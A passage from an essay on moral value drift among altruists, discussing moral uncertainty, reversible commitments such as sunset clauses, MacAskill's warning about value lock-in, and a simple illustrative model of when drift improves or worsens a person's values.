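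He suggests making drift harder by choosing qualifications that are less useful outside altruistic work, such as a degree in development economics instead of general economics. Such qualifications also make it harder to act on a better idea. A development economist who comes to think that animals matter more than she had realised would waste some of her training if she acted on that view, which gives her a motive to reject it.

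### Leaving room for correction

The case for staying open to value drift begins with moral uncertainty. If a woman is 80 per cent sure of her moral view and binds her later self to it, she has a one-in-five chance of binding herself to a mistake. But uncertainty alone doesn't show that she should leave the decision to her later self. She should do so if that self is more than 80 per cent likely to be right, but not if years of comfort or propaganda will have made her less reliable.

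Williams argues that our society is probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing what it is. People can sometimes guard against a particular error, for instance by becoming vegan if they are unsure whether animals matter morally. But a country that fears it is fighting too many wars might instead be failing to rescue people from tyrants, so it has no safe option. Money spent guarding against one possible wrong is also unavailable for guarding against others, and nobody can take precautions against a wrong that nobody has thought of.

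Williams therefore recommends preparing to correct mistakes of any kind, partly by doing research and getting the results to people who can use them. A philosopher might know that we should protect conscious beings, a scientist that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer how to make nets that don't harm them, but dolphins won't benefit until someone combines this knowledge and persuades fishermen or legislators to act on it.

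The other part is having the resources to change. If Americans decided to stop eating meat, half a million workers in meat processing would need new jobs and farmers would have to grow different crops. A country with savings could manage this more easily than one with large debts, and could also compensate anyone it had wronged. Likewise, if Alice takes on a mortgage that uses up her salary, she may be unable to return to giving a tenth even if she decides she should.

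Williams also warns against laws that are hard to undo. In 1919 the United States wrote Prohibition into its constitution, so a simple majority of later legislators could not end it even after seeing its effects. He prefers sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it. Alice could have pledged a tenth for five years at a time. That would have let her learn from experience, but also let her stop without ever deciding that she had been wrong.

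Williams gives the example of the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent the Civil War. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery, and no later amendment could have changed this. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be mistaken.

It sometimes seems right to make moral change difficult. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, is very hard to repeal, and hardly anyone would want it to lapse unless Congress renewed it. Protecting people from slavery also makes it easier for a society to discover its mistakes, because slavery silences those with the most reason to object to it.

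In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns against value lock-in, in which one set of values dominates the world for an extremely long time, perhaps because its supporters use advanced AI to enforce it. If this had happened when nearly everyone accepted slavery, there might never have been an abolition movement. MacAskill wants moral views to keep competing, and accepts that this may require some permanent protections.

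Nesov's argument, by contrast, seems to favour lock-in, since future people with different values will not shape the world according to ours. Anyone certain of her values and able to enforce them would have reason to. MacAskill's warning applies to people who think that they, or whoever gained the power to enforce their values, might be wrong.

### A simple model

Whether a person should welcome drift depends on how wrong her values already are, how strongly drift pulls them towards the right ones, and how much of the drift is random. The following model is only an illustration and doesn't come from the literature.

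Suppose there is a right share of income to give away, and a person's view of it is wrong by *e* percentage points. Drift closes a fraction *k* of this gap, because she learns from experience and argument. It also adds a random error, because she happens to make certain friends or move to a certain city. These random errors average zero and have a standard deviation, or typical size, of *s*. Squaring the total error gives large mistakes more weight than small ones:

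squared error before drift = *e*²

expected squared error after drift = (1 − *k*)²*e*² + *s*²

Drift therefore helps on average only if *s*² is less than *e*²(2*k* − *k*²). If *k* is 0.2 and *s* is 4, the results are:

| Present error, in percentage points | Squared error before drift | Expected squared error after drift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 21.8 |
| 6.7 | 44 | 44 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 |
| 20 | 400 | 272 |

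Suppose people should give 11 per cent. Drift helps, on average, a man who thinks they should give 1 per cent, because he is wrong by ten points. The same kind of drift harms a woman who thinks they should give 8 per cent, because she is wrong by only three. This is true even without squaring the errors. If the random errors follow a bell curve, his average error falls from 10 points to 8.1, while hers rises from 3 to 3.7. Even so, he has about a 31 per cent chance of ending up further from the right answer than he began.

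Suppose the man believes he is wrong by only three points. He will expect drift to more than double his squared error, so he will resist a change that would help him on average. This is a realistic danger if people overrate their moral views as they seem to overrate their character. A woman who is wrong by three points but, out of modesty, assumes she is wrong by ten makes the opposite mistake and welcomes drift that will probably harm her.

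Drift can be expected to improve even very bad values only if something pulls the person towards the right answer. Without that pull, *k* is zero and her expected squared error rises from *e*² to *e*² + *s*², however wrong she was. Someone who adopts whatever opinions are fashionable therefore can't expect her values to get better just because they started out bad.

Drift might also pull people towards the average instead of the truth. In reply to Marisa Jurczyk's 2019 question, one writer predicted this and concluded that drift would tend to harm effective altruists, whose values the writer thought unusually good, and help people with unusually bad values. Suppose most people think the right share is 2 per cent. Moving a fifth of the way towards that figure would take the woman from 8 per cent to 6.8 and the man from 1 per cent to 1.2. If the right share is 11 per cent, she would end up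 further from it and he would end up slightly closer. If it is 2 per cent, both would end up closer.

People can accept part of a drift and resist the rest. In the original model, if the woman could reduce the random part from 4 points to 1, her expected squared error after drift would be 6.8 instead of 21.8. That is less than the 9 she started with, so drift would now help her too.

Waiting can reduce random change. Alice could have resolved to keep giving a tenth for a year after she first wanted to stop, and to spend some of that year explaining her reasons for stopping to someone who disagreed. By the end of the year, a bad month or a new friend's opinion might no longer have influenced her. Unlike the Russian's document, this would have left the final decision to her older self. But it would not have removed steady influences, such as the comfort of having more money.

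In practice, nobody can measure *e*, *k* or *s*. Values also don't lie along a single line, since a person may become kinder to her family while caring less about strangers. Above all, the model assumes that there is a right answer. An anti-realist can replace it with what the person would value after full reflection, but different ways of reflecting may lead to different answers. If one would lead Alice to give 3 per cent and another 12 per cent, moving from 10 per cent to 5 per cent would bring her closer to the first answer and take her further from the second.
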